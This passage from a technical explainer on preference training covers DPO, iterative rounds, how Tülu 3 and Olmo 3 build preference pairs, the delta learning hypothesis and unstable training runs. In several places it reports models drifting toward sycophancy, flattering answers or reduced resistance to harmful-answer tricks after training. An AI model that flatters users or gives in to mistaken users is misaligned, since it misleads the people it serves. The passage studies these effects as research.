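which is the solution for a single round with β cut in half. With β at 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by 2.7 after one round and by 7.4 after two. In k rounds, β effectively shrinks to β/k, although the setting in the code never changes. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so the formula gives a direction rather than a forecast. It does mean that a developer who resets the reference in every round is loosening the restraint on the model, and that the errors of a fixed reward model will compound.

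The evidence for renewing the judge is fairly direct. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) trains a model to suggest follow-up queries, using a predictor of click-through rate (how often users click a suggestion) to guide preference training. The score on one task rose from 63.05 to 70.50 when the predictor was updated in each round, but only to 64.08 when the original predictor was kept throughout, so updating made the improvement about seven times as large. After the third round the gains became negligible, and on another task the score fell from 30.72 to 30.11. Query suggestion is a narrow task with plentiful click data, so these numbers may not transfer to a general assistant, but the comparison isolates the effect of a fixed judge better than Meta's reports do.

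Reward models in a production chat system appear to go out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) retrains its reward model each time a new batch of preferences arrives. On batches collected after its training data, a reward model picked the preferred response 55 to 60 per cent of the time for static chats and 50 to 55 per cent for interactive ones. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent. Adding new data did not noticeably improve accuracy on old batches. The paper takes the absence of conflict between batches as support for its iterative method, and suggests that each batch captures different preferences. Alternatively, the labels may be noisy and the model may learn little from any batch that carries over to others. In either case, a reward model trained once would predict preferences poorly a few rounds later.

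Iteration also lets developers fix side effects as they appear. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model to stop siding with users too readily in situations that affect other people. Each epoch builds new preference pairs from the current model and then updates it, whereas an epoch in most class projects is another pass over the same data. During training, the model began to write some responses in the voice of one of the people involved instead of an assistant's. The developers fixed this with one more epoch, in which the model classified its own responses by speaker and the pairs favoured the assistant's voice. With a fixed dataset, a student could only have changed β or stopped training earlier.

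*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) finds that repeatedly training a model on its own output rarely strengthens a trait when the fine-tuning uses synthetic documents. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) In the paper's examples, which include a tendency toward misaligned behaviour, traits grew stronger only when the sample was as small as 30, and with larger samples they held steady or faded. But the paper also points out that preference training can amplify traits through a mechanism that plain imitation lacks. If users favour warm or flattering answers and developers keep updating on their choices, each round can push the model a little further that way.

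### Where the loop failed for Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues tried two forms of iteration and left both out of the final recipe. One was rejection sampling. They trained an initial model on their SFT and preference data, had it generate several new responses to each SFT prompt, and asked a reward model or an LLM judge to rank these together with the original response. The best response became the new SFT target, and the others could supply preference pairs. They would then rerun the whole pipeline until scores stopped rising. The gains were too small to justify the compute.

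They offer two observations to explain this. Strong judges are vital, and publicly available models often struggled to pick the best candidate. Results were also much better when the judge could keep the original response than when it had to choose a new one. The original responses came largely from GPT-4o, other leading models and people, so an 8B model's best attempt would often be worse. Meta, by contrast, had no stronger public model to copy when it trained its 405B model, and it had a reward model trained on its own human annotations. The same procedure can therefore be worthwhile for a company at the frontier even if it is wasteful for a team that can buy responses from a better model.

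The second attempt was online DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but generates the pairs during training. The current model writes two responses, a reward model labels one as better, and the model is updated immediately. Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model for one pass over about 82,000 public preference pairs, then on their own mathematics pairs. Starting from one of their DPO models, they ran 200,000 episodes on mathematics problems at various sampling temperatures and KL penalties. GSM8K scores improved little or not at all, and MATH scores fell.

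They did not establish why or pursue the method much further, suggesting only that other ways of sampling or a different reward model might help. In their RLVR experiments, where a program checked the answers, reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem improved both benchmarks at 8B. Both methods train on fresh responses from the current model, but a learned reward model, unlike an answer checker, can score a fluent wrong solution above a correct one. That may explain the different results, though the algorithms differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Meta's experience with code fits the same explanation, since its largest model benefited from training on its own output only after that output was filtered by running the code.

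Neither result shows that iteration is unimportant in production. Lambert and colleagues note that most open recipes use less data and fewer rounds than closed ones, and do not claim to match closed recipes in scale. Their negative results apply to a team with public judges, a limited budget and access to a stronger model's answers.

### What one pass through fixed data teaches

A student who can't change the dataset treats every disappointing result as a problem with the settings. If the loss levels off, the student can only try a different learning rate, a different β or more passes, and is then likely to overfit to the pairs. Meta, by contrast, gave its annotators harder prompts as the model improved, focusing on areas where it still lagged. Ai2 responded to weak instruction-following by generating 29,980 instruction-following examples. A student who spends a project tuning β learns a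 real skill, but may conclude that post-training is mostly tuning.

A fixed dataset also makes quality look like a property of the data alone, and students choose UltraFeedback because it has a good reputation. In a running pipeline, the usefulness of a preference pair depends on which model is training on it, and declines as that model moves away from the responses in the pair, as the fixed click predictor and the ageing reward models both illustrate. After a single pass, a model's excessive apologizing seems to be an unavoidable effect of the algorithm, so the student either accepts it or trains less. Developers who have another round can treat it as a fault in the data and correct it.

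Students could learn this part of the process without a larger budget. In Stanford's Countdown project, a program labels the responses, so new preference pairs take only the time to generate them. After the first preference stage, a student could sample new pairs from the trained model, label them, reset the reference and train again, then compare the result with a second pass over the old pairs. For a fair comparison, β should be twice as large in each of the two rounds as in the single-round run, because resetting the reference otherwise halves the effective penalty. An unreliable judge may have hurt online DPO in Tülu 3, whereas a program that checks arithmetic makes almost no mistakes. Countdown is therefore useful for learning how the loop works, but its results would be a misleading guide to how often the loop succeeds with a less reliable judge.

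## Preference pairs and the models that judge them

A program can check two answers to a Countdown puzzle and label them, but most chatbot requests can't be checked that way. If a user asks for a letter of condolence, a person or a model has to read two drafts and pick the better one. Anyone building a preference dataset therefore has to decide which people or models will write the drafts and judge them, and how many pairs are enough.

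### Ratings by hand

In September 2019 OpenAI published code for training GPT-2 on human comparisons. Gwern, an independent writer, spent that winter adapting it to folk music on two consumer graphics cards, and described the results in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. The starting model was a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on Irish tunes in ABC, a plain-text music notation. In each round the model generated new pieces, Gwern compared them in pairs, a reward model learned from the choices, and PPO trained the music model to score higher on the reward model.

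After 23 rounds and about 7,400 ratings, Gwern compared tuned and untuned music samples blind, and the tuned ones won 93 of 210 comparisons. Two equally good models would produce a result that low about one time in eighteen, so the test does not show that training made the music worse, but it does rule out a large improvement. Gwern mainly suspects that there were too few ratings, since OpenAI's researchers had needed up to 60,000 for some text tasks. The reward model also learned the ratings poorly and was easy to fool.

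OpenAI had written the code for English prose, and it gave −1 to any sample without a full stop near the beginning. ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1, and training could not work until Gwern removed the rule. Students who adapt someone else's labeling code to a new task can easily hit a similar bug.

Gwern's ratings were on-policy, and each round added new ones, as in Meta's loops. But there were too few, because one person can't supply hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Later open recipes therefore used a language model as the judge.

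### How Tülu 3 makes a pair

Ai2 adapted its procedure from the one used to create UltraFeedback. The developers start with a prompt, which may come from the SFT mixture, from the same sources but unused in SFT, or from UltraFeedback itself. They create other prompts by adding a checkable constraint, such as a word limit, to an existing instruction.

For each prompt, Tülu 3 picks four models at random from a pool, and each writes a response. The pool has 22 outside models, from Falcon 7B and the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 up to Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o. For some prompts, the Tülu SFT model writes one of the responses, which makes those pairs on-policy.

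GPT-4o then rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty (roughly, whether the response conveys how certain its claims are) and truthfulness. The developers average the four ratings, take the response with the highest average as the chosen one, and draw the rejected one at random from those with a lower average.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain in exactly three sentences why the Moon has phases", and the judge gives these invented ratings:

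| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, but in four sentences | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.50 |
| B: three sentences, one detail wrong | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| C: correct, but ten rambling sentences | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.50 |
| D: explains eclipses instead | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |

Response A is chosen, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being the rejected response. If D is drawn, the gap is 2.5 points, and almost any judge would agree with the label. If B is drawn, the gap is 0.25, which is one point on one of the four ratings. If GPT-4o had rated B's truthfulness 4, A and B would have tied, and with a 5, B would have won. DPO gives A-over-B and A-over-D the same kind of label because its loss doesn't use the ratings. The A-over-B pair also trains the model in a way its developers don't want, because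 it favors a response that breaks the three-sentence limit over one that obeys it.

The released data probably contains many pairs like this. Lambert and colleagues generated more than 66,000 pairs from prompts with added constraints and used programs to check whether the chosen responses met them. Only about 26,000 pairs passed, so roughly six in ten of the responses that GPT-4o rated highest had broken a constraint. Training on the cleaned pairs raised the IFEval score by only about one point and slightly lowered the average, and they put the uncleaned set in the final mix. Apparently a pair can be useful even when its chosen response is wrong.

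The developers built another set without a judge. They started with prompts that contain several constraints and had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to relax one of them. They used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response, since it no longer satisfied the original prompt. The two responses in each pair differ mainly in whether they obey that constraint. Adding nearly 20,000 of these pairs improved IFEval significantly and barely lowered scores on other benchmarks. Persona-based preference pairs for mathematics and code did not improve their target benchmarks, so the developers dropped them.

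### What changing the data did

Of the 271,409 pairs in the final 8B mix, 116,355 reuse SFT prompts, 65,530 have added constraints, 41,635 use UltraFeedback's prompts, about 28,000 use prompts from WildChat, and 19,890 come from the relaxed-constraint method. For the 70B model, the developers left out the relaxed-constraint pairs and added 82,783 with WildChat prompts that SFT had not used, bringing the total to 334,302. Each mix has only 19,444 on-policy pairs, about 7 per cent of the 8B total.

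Lambert and colleagues chose these mixes after many trials. At 8B, the averages they list for different combinations range from 60.5 to 62.3. The best combination left out the relaxed-constraint pairs. Including them gave an average of 62.0, a small loss the developers accepted for a better IFEval score. The gaps between neighbouring combinations are about as small as the differences between random seeds in SFT, so the ranking near the top is not very reliable.

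Larger sets of unique prompts improved scores on several benchmarks. The developers also tried to enlarge UltraFeedback without new prompts. Each of its 64,000 prompts comes with four responses, which form six pairs, so they could expand the dataset to 180,000 and then 383,000 pairs. On average, the largest version did no better than the smallest, and scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP fell slightly. One reason may be that three comparisons are enough to rank four responses. The other three pairs repeat that information and add no new kinds of request.

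In a comparison of prompts from the same sources, those that the SFT stage had not used did slightly better than 100,000 that it had. With WildChat at 8B, however, reused prompts alone worked better than reused and unused prompts together. The final mixes contain both kinds.

On-policy responses, those written by the SFT model itself, helped more clearly. For the same prompts, the developers built one set of pairs entirely from other models' responses, one in which the SFT model wrote one response in every pair, and a third that blended the two. Including the SFT model's responses improved the average compared with the fully off-policy set. In an on-policy pair, the rejected response often shows a mistake the model makes, so lowering its probability changes what the model writes.

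To compare judges, Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a DPO model on each set of labels. The DPO models averaged 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B's, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo's, 56.9 with GPT-4o Mini's and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B's. The developers picked GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and easy to run in batches. The averages differ by at most 0.7 points, so an open 70B judge looks like an adequate substitute. The comparison covers only strong judges, so it doesn't show how well a model small enough for a student's own GPU would label the pairs.

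The whole mix beat plain UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and by 3.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback falls further behind at 70B because most of its responses come from models weaker than the one being trained. Keeping the prompts from existing datasets but regenerating the responses and labels also improved results, so some of the gain comes from newer models in the pool. But a group that included one of the Tülu developers soon found that weak models can also produce useful pairs, so the strength of the responses is not all that matters.

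### Learning from the gap between two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that preference training can improve a model even when both responses in each pair are worse than what the model already writes, as long as one is better than the other. The "delta" is this difference in quality. SFT on the chosen responses alone should make the model worse, because the model would learn to imitate responses worse than its own.

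The first test used an easily counted trait, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81, and nearly every word became a heading. When the pairs were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely moved. The model had learned to write more headings rather than to write three, and it went far past any example it had seen.

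The larger test started from the Tülu 3 8B model after SFT and used Tülu's own preference prompts. One small model wrote every chosen response and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better, so no judge evaluated the responses. The averages below cover eleven of Ai2's benchmarks and exclude the safety tests.

| Pairs used for DPO | Chosen-response model's own average | Average after DPO | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval |
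|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (8B model after SFT) | — | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | — | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

The best of the cheap datasets performed as well as Tülu's, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for Tülu's. Generating its responses took about 6 per cent of the computation needed for Tülu's. It also needed no GPT-4o labeling, which Geng and colleagues estimate cost Ai2 about 10,000 dollars. Starting from OLMo 2 7B after SFT, the same recipe gained 5.0 points, against 4.8 with the preference data Ai2 had made for that model.

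Preferring the larger model's response turned out to be a fairly good labeling rule. When GPT-4o relabeled the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, it agreed with the rule 80.5 per cent of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. Wrong labels on a fifth of the pairs therefore seem to do little harm, at least when the errors are not systematic.

To see how large the gap must be, the researchers paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations. Gains grew with the gap between the two models' average ratings up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, making them better added little. Tülu's pairs and the best cheap pairs both have gaps above 0.55, which may be why they performed alike. Two combinations left the student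 worse than before training: those that preferred the 72B model's responses over the 32B's and over the 14B's. In both, the two models were far stronger than the 8B student, and training lowered the probability of the good responses along with the slightly less good ones.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a classifier that answers yes or no depending on which side of a plane an input falls. An arrow perpendicular to the plane describes each classifier, and for the inputs in the proof its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the perfect classifier's. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80 per cent accuracy, 54 degrees gives 70, and 72 degrees gives 60. Let the student be the 80 per cent classifier, θ<sub>0</sub>, and let the 70 per cent and 60 per cent classifiers, θ<sub>c</sub> and θ<sub>r</sub>, supply the chosen and rejected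 answers. On inputs where the two teachers agree, their contributions cancel. On average, training moves the student's arrow along θ<sub>c</sub> − θ<sub>r</sub>, with both scaled to length one. The student improves when

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle \text{student's error},\ \text{error in }\theta_c-\theta_r\rangle \;>\;0$$

where each α is the cosine of a classifier's angle to the truth, and "error" means the part of an arrow that is perpendicular to the truth. The cosines here are 0.59, 0.31 and 0.81, so the first term is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. The second term is large only if the teachers' errors line up with the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the second term is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs improve the student, although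 both teachers are worse than it is.

The proof depends on the errors being unrelated. Language models learn from much of the same web text and from one another's output, so their errors may overlap more than random vectors would. The difference between two models can also include undesirable traits. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5B version, and the student trained on that pair lost more resistance to such tricks than the student trained on Tülu's data.

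### How Olmo 3 combines the two kinds of pair

Ai2 adopted the method for Olmo 3 but still used a judge for some of the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe the preference data for the version that answers directly in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In 125,000 pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked both responses from a pool of 23 open models, taking the gap in quality into account. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues found that the unjudged half increased the model's tendency to give in to mistaken users more than the judged half did.

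For the version that reasons at length, Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the same responses. Their 7B model averaged 70.3 before this stage. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B averages 83.2. DPO on pairs that prefer the 32B responses to 0.6B ones raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned from better data in SFT and had nothing left to gain from imitation. The IFEval score, however, fell by 4.5 points after DPO.

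They also ran the pipeline without DPO, which tests their claim that preference training prepares a model for reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model trained with DPO averaged 74.1 and the model trained without it averaged 71.9. The two often scored about the same on tasks that the reinforcement learning targeted directly. The DPO model kept its lead mainly on benchmarks that reinforcement learning did not improve. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison supports the claim but is not conclusive.

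### When two generators are not enough

Labeling responses by the size of the model that wrote them removes the need for a judge, but it also leaves the dataset with responses from only two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this is a serious weakness. One of the models they trained, OLMo 2 1B after SFT, is close to toy size. They kept the prompts from the preference mixture that Ai2 had built for that model, which Ohio State's students also use, but replaced the responses with new ones from pairs of models in the same family, labeled by size. Training on the original data, which has responses from many models and labels from an LLM judge, raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 38.8 to 43.6. Training on the two-model datasets changed it by −0.1 on average.

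Their explanation uses a short piece of probability. Take any surface feature, such as bullet points, and suppose the chosen-response model uses it in a fraction *p*<sub>*c*</sub> of its responses and the rejected-response model in a fraction *p*<sub>*r*</sub>. Someone who sees only the bullet points guesses that the response with bullets is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have them. If *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the larger, the guess is right with probability

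$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_c-p_r)$$

If the larger model uses bullets 80 per cent of the time and the smaller one 30 per cent, bullet points alone identify the chosen response in 75 per cent of pairs. A model in training can then lower its loss by learning to write bullets, whether or not they improve quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the imbalance stays the same. Balancing bullet use across the whole dataset also gives little protection. If the larger model uses more bullets than the smaller one in mathematics and fewer in code, the differences may cancel overall, but the model in training sees the prompt and can learn the right cue for each subject. If the responses come from a pool of models, the one that uses the most bullets sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one,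 so bullets become a much less useful cue.

The data fit this account. A simple classifier that saw only formatting features of answers to grade-school mathematics problems ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83 per cent of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, and every time for another pair of models. Students learned to separate chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on two-writer data than on the original data, but without a matching gain in benchmark scores.

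In a further test, Curci and colleagues used nine writers ranked by benchmark scores, again without a judge. Three of four students did better than on two-writer data. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, while a 7B Mistral model did not benefit. All these gains were well below those from the original judged data. Variety among the writers therefore explains part of the difference, and the judge, or the quality of the original responses, probably explains much of the rest.

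These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues. OLMo 2 7B gained 5 points from pairs labeled by size, while OLMo 2 1B gained nothing. Model size may be the reason, but the two experiments also used different prompts and different writers. Curci and colleagues never tried the Qwen 2.5 3B-over-1.5B pair that had worked best. In their Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82 per cent of the time, whereas in the Qwen 2.5 pairs it was shorter on average. Length can't fully explain the difference, because Curci and colleagues' OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length gap and also failed. Settling the question would require training the 1B and 7B models on the same pairs.

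### Ready-made pairs for a half-billion-parameter model

A Stanford student who runs DPO on UltraFeedback trains a half-billion-parameter model on responses from much larger ones. Even the two models that Geng and colleagues call weak would be strong teachers for it. On their benchmarks, those models average 57.5 (3B) and 45.8 (1.5B), while Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, Alibaba's own tuned version of the model that Stanford assigns, averages 34.3.

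Suppose a small model gives each token of its own 200-token answers a typical probability of 0.6, and each token of a large model's answer of the same length 0.4. The large model's answer is then about 10<sup>35</sup> times less likely. If that answer is the rejected one, DPO can halve its probability without any visible effect, since the small model would never have written it. The benefit depends on the change spreading to answers the small model does write. It evidently can, because OLMo 2 1B gained almost 5 points on judged pairs, but smaller models depend more on this indirect effect.

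The smallest model in these DPO experiments has about one billion parameters, so any claim about a model with 0.5 billion is an extrapolation. The value of unique prompts probably carries over, since the finding is more about the contents of the data than about the model trained on it. A student can't make up for a small dataset by forming all six pairs from each UltraFeedback prompt, and would do better to use the same GPU time on new prompts. But new labels cost money. At the price Geng and colleagues estimate for Tülu's labels, $250, the amount of an Ohio State student's Tinker credit, would buy about 6,800 pairs, slightly fewer than the number of ratings Gwern collected by hand.

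The choice between strong judges will probably matter even less for a student than it did for Ai2, because a class project differs from a production recipe in so many other ways. The student still needs some judge, or at least a varied pool of writers. A student could label pairs by writer size, using one 3B and one 1.5B model. This inexpensive method worked well for an 8B model, but the closest small-scale evidence suggests that it may do nothing. The comparison with UltraFeedback may also turn out differently for a small model. Tülu's mix had its largest advantage at 70B, where UltraFeedback's responses came mostly from models weaker than the one being trained. Nearly every response in UltraFeedback is better than what a half-billion-parameter model would write, so the dataset's age should matter less than it did for Ai2.

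On-policy pairs could well matter more at this size, because other models' answers are so far from anything the student would write. They are also quick to produce, since the model is so small. But Ai2's method of pairing the student's response with an outside model's would work badly. Tülu's 8B model could sometimes beat a model drawn from a pool that includes Falcon 7B. A half-billion-parameter model would lose nearly every time, so the label would mostly indicate which response the student wrote, and the formatting shortcut that Curci and colleagues describe would return.

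Sampling both responses from the student, as Stanford's Countdown task does, avoids this, but many of the pairs are then ties. If the model solves a puzzle with probability *p*, two attempts differ in outcome with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At a success rate of 10 per cent, only 18 per cent of pairs are usable, so 10,000 usable pairs require about 111,000 responses. At 50 per cent, they require 40,000. For open-ended requests, the two responses will often be about equally poor, so most pairs the judge compares will be near-ties like A and B in the Moon example. Judge quality hardly mattered when Ai2 compared strong judges on responses from a varied pool, but it could matter a good deal here.

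## Unstable training in preference optimization and reinforcement learning

Preference training can leave a model worse than it was after SFT, even when the pairs are good. The code may have a bug that makes it optimize something other than the intended objective. A setting such as β or the learning rate (how large a step each update takes) may be wrong for the model and data. Or the code and settings may be fine, but the method can't improve the model further, for instance because the model can't learn anything useful from the pairs. All three problems can produce the same disappointing score, but tuning the settings won't fix a bug, and fixing the code won't help if the pairs are useless.

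Bugs are the easiest to prove, because correct code satisfies certain equalities at any settings. For example, the DPO loss must start at 0.69. A bad setting shows up in a sweep, which is a series of runs that vary one or two settings. A real limit is the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out the other explanations first, and few students have the budget for that.

### A class project that got stuck

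A pair of students in Stanford's 2025 CS224R class never found out which of these they faced. On the default project's leaderboard, their SFT model beat the reference model 5 per cent of the time and their best DPO model 9.75 per cent, just short of the 10 per cent threshold. Their other attempts did worse than SFT. A DPO model trained on 5,000 pairs won 2.75 per cent of the time, and models trained with two variants of the DPO loss, or on pairs written by GPT-4.1 mini, won between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent. On Countdown, RLOO scored 0.12, against 0.18 for their best SFT run.

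The students tried β values from 0.01 to 0.2, learning rates from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> and up to 61,000 preference pairs. They found no serious bug and blamed the data, the small model and DPO's sensitivity to its settings.

The students' DPO loss stayed close to 0.69, but that alone doesn't establish that the model learned nothing, because the loss depends on β times the difference between the two log-ratios. With β at 0.01, training could increase the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by a factor of 22,000, and the loss would fall only to 0.64. Plotting the log-ratios before multiplying by β is more informative. The students did this for one run, and the average stayed close to zero, so the model probably moved very little in that run.

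A rough calculation suggests why. Adam, the optimizer in most of these projects, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per update, so the learning rate times the number of updates limits how much a weight can change in total. The run on 5,000 pairs made about 160 updates at 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which allows a total change of about 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Ai2's final DPO run for Tülu 3 8B made about 2,100 updates at up to 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which allows about 10<sup>−3</sup>, roughly thirty times as much. The comparison ignores how the learning rate changes during a run, but the gap is wide enough to make undertraining a serious possibility.

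By contrast, the model seemed to change too much when the students used more pairs, up to 61,000. It began to repeat itself and mix in symbols from other languages. The loss fell steadily on the pairs from GPT-4.1 mini, so the model could learn something with this code. However, the students had allowed chosen responses up to 800 tokens and rejected ones only 400, so the model may have learned little more than to tell long responses from short ones. On balance, unsuitable settings and pairs seem a more likely cause than a bug.

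Their IPO run had a more obvious problem. They set the coefficient β to 0.01, so IPO's target for the unscaled difference between the log-ratios, 1/(2β), was 50. The loss started at 50², or 2,500. Even if training had made the chosen response e times likelier relative to the rejected one, the loss would have dropped only to 2,401, a change that is easy to miss on a noisy curve.

A numerical fault can also stop training without any error message. To save memory, many scripts store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> apart. An update of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> is over a hundred times smaller, so rounding removes it and the weight never changes. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimizer solves the problem. The Stanford pair trained in 32-bit precision, which rules out this fault for them.

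### Length-normalized DPO

Students who look to Tülu 3 for better settings run into its length-normalized loss, in which |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

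Dividing by length gives each response its own effective coefficient, β/|*y*|. With β = 5, a 50-token response has a coefficient of 0.1, the same as in standard DPO with β = 0.1. A 10-token response has 0.5, and a 500-token response has 0.01. No single β in the standard loss reproduces this, because the normalized loss at β = 5 constrains short responses more strongly than the standard loss does at β = 0.1, and long responses much more weakly.

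For two 200-token responses, standard DPO with β at 0.1 reaches a margin of 1 when the log-ratios differ by 10. The normalized loss with β at 5 needs a difference of 40, or about 10 per cent per token in each direction. It therefore lets the model move four times as far, even though its β is fifty times larger and looks stricter. If a student uses a β of 0.1 in the normalized loss, the log-ratios must differ by 2,000, and in practice nothing holds the model near its reference.

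The normalized loss also removes an easy way for a model to lower its loss without learning anything about quality. Human and model judges tend to favour longer responses, so chosen responses are often longer. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. In standard DPO with β at 0.1, the margin rises by 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3, although the model hasn't learned to tell the responses apart. The normalized margin doesn't change, because the average log-probability per token rises by 0.01 in both responses. Lambert and colleagues note that the original DPO paper proposed this variant, but that researchers didn't find settings that worked well until 2024.

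### What a sweep looks like at Ai2

Lambert and colleagues chose their loss and β based on an early trial of eleven runs, all using UltraFeedback and starting from the same 8B SFT model. SimPO, one of the methods they tried, drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses.

| Method | β | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
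| SFT model before preference training | — | — | — | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1 | 57.3 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 46.8 |
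| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 | 55.5 |
| PPO | 0.0325 | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 | 54.5 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1 | 52.9 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1 | 51.8 |

Eight of the eleven runs scored below the model they started from, and one tied with it. The best run gained 1.6 points and the worst lost 8.9. DPO can therefore make a model worse even for an experienced team with well-tested code, just as it can for a student on a first run.

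The runs with three passes at 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> differ only in β, and their scores rise steadily as β grows from 2 to 15. At 15, the model only matches its starting score, so the strong constraint prevented both damage and improvement. Ai2 found two better ways to limit how far the model moved at β = 5. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth raised the score from 53.4 to 56.1, and making one pass instead of three raised it to 57.3. The best run lies between the other two at that β in learning rate times updates, a rough measure of movement. Many class scripts make three passes by default, which in this sweep was enough to leave the model worse than it started instead of better.

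The sweep doesn't show that length normalization beats the standard loss. Ai2 ran standard DPO at only one setting, with three passes, and it scored 55.2, higher than the normalized loss with β at 5 and the same learning rate and number of passes. One pass of standard DPO might have done as well as the winner. Some of the smaller gaps may also be no larger than the difference between two random seeds.

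### When the chosen response also loses probability

Even when a student's DPO code is correct, a falling loss can hide a failure. The loss depends only on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one. If both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster, the loss improves while the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

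DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even as its loss falls, as in this invented example. A model answers a question with one word and gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "Never" 0.3 and "Yes" 0.1. The training pair prefers "No" to "Never". The model scores each word by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that word, and the vectors for "No" and "Never" are very similar. Training can separate them only by pushing the internal state along the small difference between the two vectors. If the vector for "Yes" points strongly in that direction, its score rises too. If the push adds 0.5 to the score of "No", nothing to "Never" and 5 to "Yes", the new probabilities are 0.06 for "No", 0.02 for "Never" and 0.92 for "Yes". With β at 1, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47, but the model now answers "Yes" instead of "No".

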